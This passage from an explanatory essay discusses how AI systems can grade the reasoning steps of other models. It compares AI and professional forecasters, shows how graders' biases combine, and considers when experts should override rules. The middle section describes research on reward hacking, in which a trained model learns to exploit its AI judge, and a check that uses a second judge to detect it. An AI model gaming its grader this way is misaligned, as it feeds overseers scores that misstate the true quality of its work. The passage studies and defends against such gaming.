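In the first column, agreement is informative, and the developer can send the 38% of steps where the verdicts differ for closer review. In the second, the verdicts agree so often that the grader seems to confirm the AI's judgment but adds almost no information. Graders should therefore record their verdict before they see the AI's, just as they should before they see an outcome.

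A developer can also divide the grading between humans and the AI, and give the AI the steps it judges better. To find out which steps those are, the developer needs cases with known answers for each type of step.

### AI systems as graders

AI graders now have a good record on steps that amount to a short-term forecast. Metaculus, a forecasting site, regularly compares a team of professional forecasters with a team of AI systems on the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the AI team's average score per question relative to the professionals, where 0 means a tie.

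| Season | AI team's score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap is far too small to show that the professionals were better. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 93% of the time. Still, four of the ten professionals did better than every individual AI system.

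The AI team consisted of the ten best systems. A team of all 274 did much worse, at −12.08, so adding more systems didn't make up for including weaker ones.

The Forecasting Research Institute found much the same on a different test, ForecastBench. In July it announced that AI systems were probably level with skilled human forecasters (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). De Neufville works with a company that makes such systems, but had written a year earlier that they couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

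An AI can learn from far more resolved cases than a person could see, as the model that learned from 6,000 pairs of research methods did. Today's best forecasting systems may have become good in a different way. Alexander (2026) explains in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that they are usually general models such as ChatGPT or Claude inside a program that guides them through a long research process. Such a system could grade step 4 by searching for every comparable pay scheme, which few human graders would have time to do.

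One objection is that an AI grader may make the same mistakes as the AI it grades. Suppose both learned about bonuses mainly from published studies, which leave out most of the failures. The first model writes that the bonus will cut departures by a fifth, and the grader rates this as plausible because it learned from the same skewed evidence.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats an AI judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise, much as in the averaging example. An AI grader can be very consistent, so most of its error may be bias. In that case, averaging its scores over a thousand runs would improve accuracy very little.

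A grader with different biases can help more. Suppose an AI has noise of 5 points and a bias of 15, so its typical error is 15.8. The 25 people from the earlier example have a typical error of 10.8. If a developer gives the AI's score and the people's average equal weight, the result depends on how their biases are related:

| Biases | Typical error of the combined score |
|---|---|
| In opposite directions | 4.1 |
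| Unrelated | 9.6 |
| In the same direction | 12.9 |

Adding the AI improves the group's score when their biases are unrelated, even though the AI is worse than the group, but worsens it when both lean the same way. A developer without outcome data can't easily find out which case applies.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) tries to detect gaming by having a second, stronger AI judge from another model family grade the same answers every 20 training steps. If the training judge's scores rise while the second judge's do not, the model is probably learning to exploit the training judge. A constant bias in either judge doesn't affect this check, because only a growing gap counts as a warning. But no gap appears if the model learns something that raises both judges' scores equally without improving its answers, so the paper treats the stronger judge's scores only as the best available estimate of quality.

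The other objection is about long horizons. AI forecasters' track record comes from questions that people could score within months. A model can quickly read every evaluation of a ten-year pay scheme, but very few exist. It may weigh the available cues better than any person, but for step 5 nobody can tell whether it has, and it can't learn from missing results.

### Cases that fit no rule

Klein's strongest reason for keeping experts involved is that some of them notice when a case fits no familiar pattern, and then stop to investigate. A formula can't do this unless its designers anticipated the problem and included a variable for it.

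Suppose a neighbouring country has just begun to recruit this ministry's teachers at twice their salary. The memo's rubric has no criterion about foreign employers, and the trials behind the table of usual effects took place where no such recruitment was happening. An experienced economist might see at once that a $4,000 bonus would now make little difference. An AI grader might detect this too, if it can search the news and the developer has asked it to look for reasons the rubric might not apply.

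An expert who notices that a case is unusual may still not know how to handle it. Kahneman and Klein give the example of firefighters in a skyscraper whose structural supports had unexpectedly lost their heat shielding. The firefighters had no earlier fires of that kind to learn from.

Experts can also see exceptions where there are none. In an invented example, a rule is right in about 65% of ordinary cases. One case in twenty is unusual, and in those the rule is right half the time and the expert 80% of the time. If the expert overrides the rule only in the unusual cases, overall accuracy rises by 1.5 percentage points. If the expert also overrides it in a fifth of the ordinary cases, and is right in about 55% of those, the extra overrides lower accuracy by 1.9 points. The rule alone would then have been more accurate.

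A developer could therefore ask experts to flag an unusual case and name the fact that makes it unusual, without changing the score themselves. Someone else can check a claim such as "a neighbouring country is offering twice the pay". An expert who only feels that something about a memo is wrong has reason to keep looking, but not yet to change the label.
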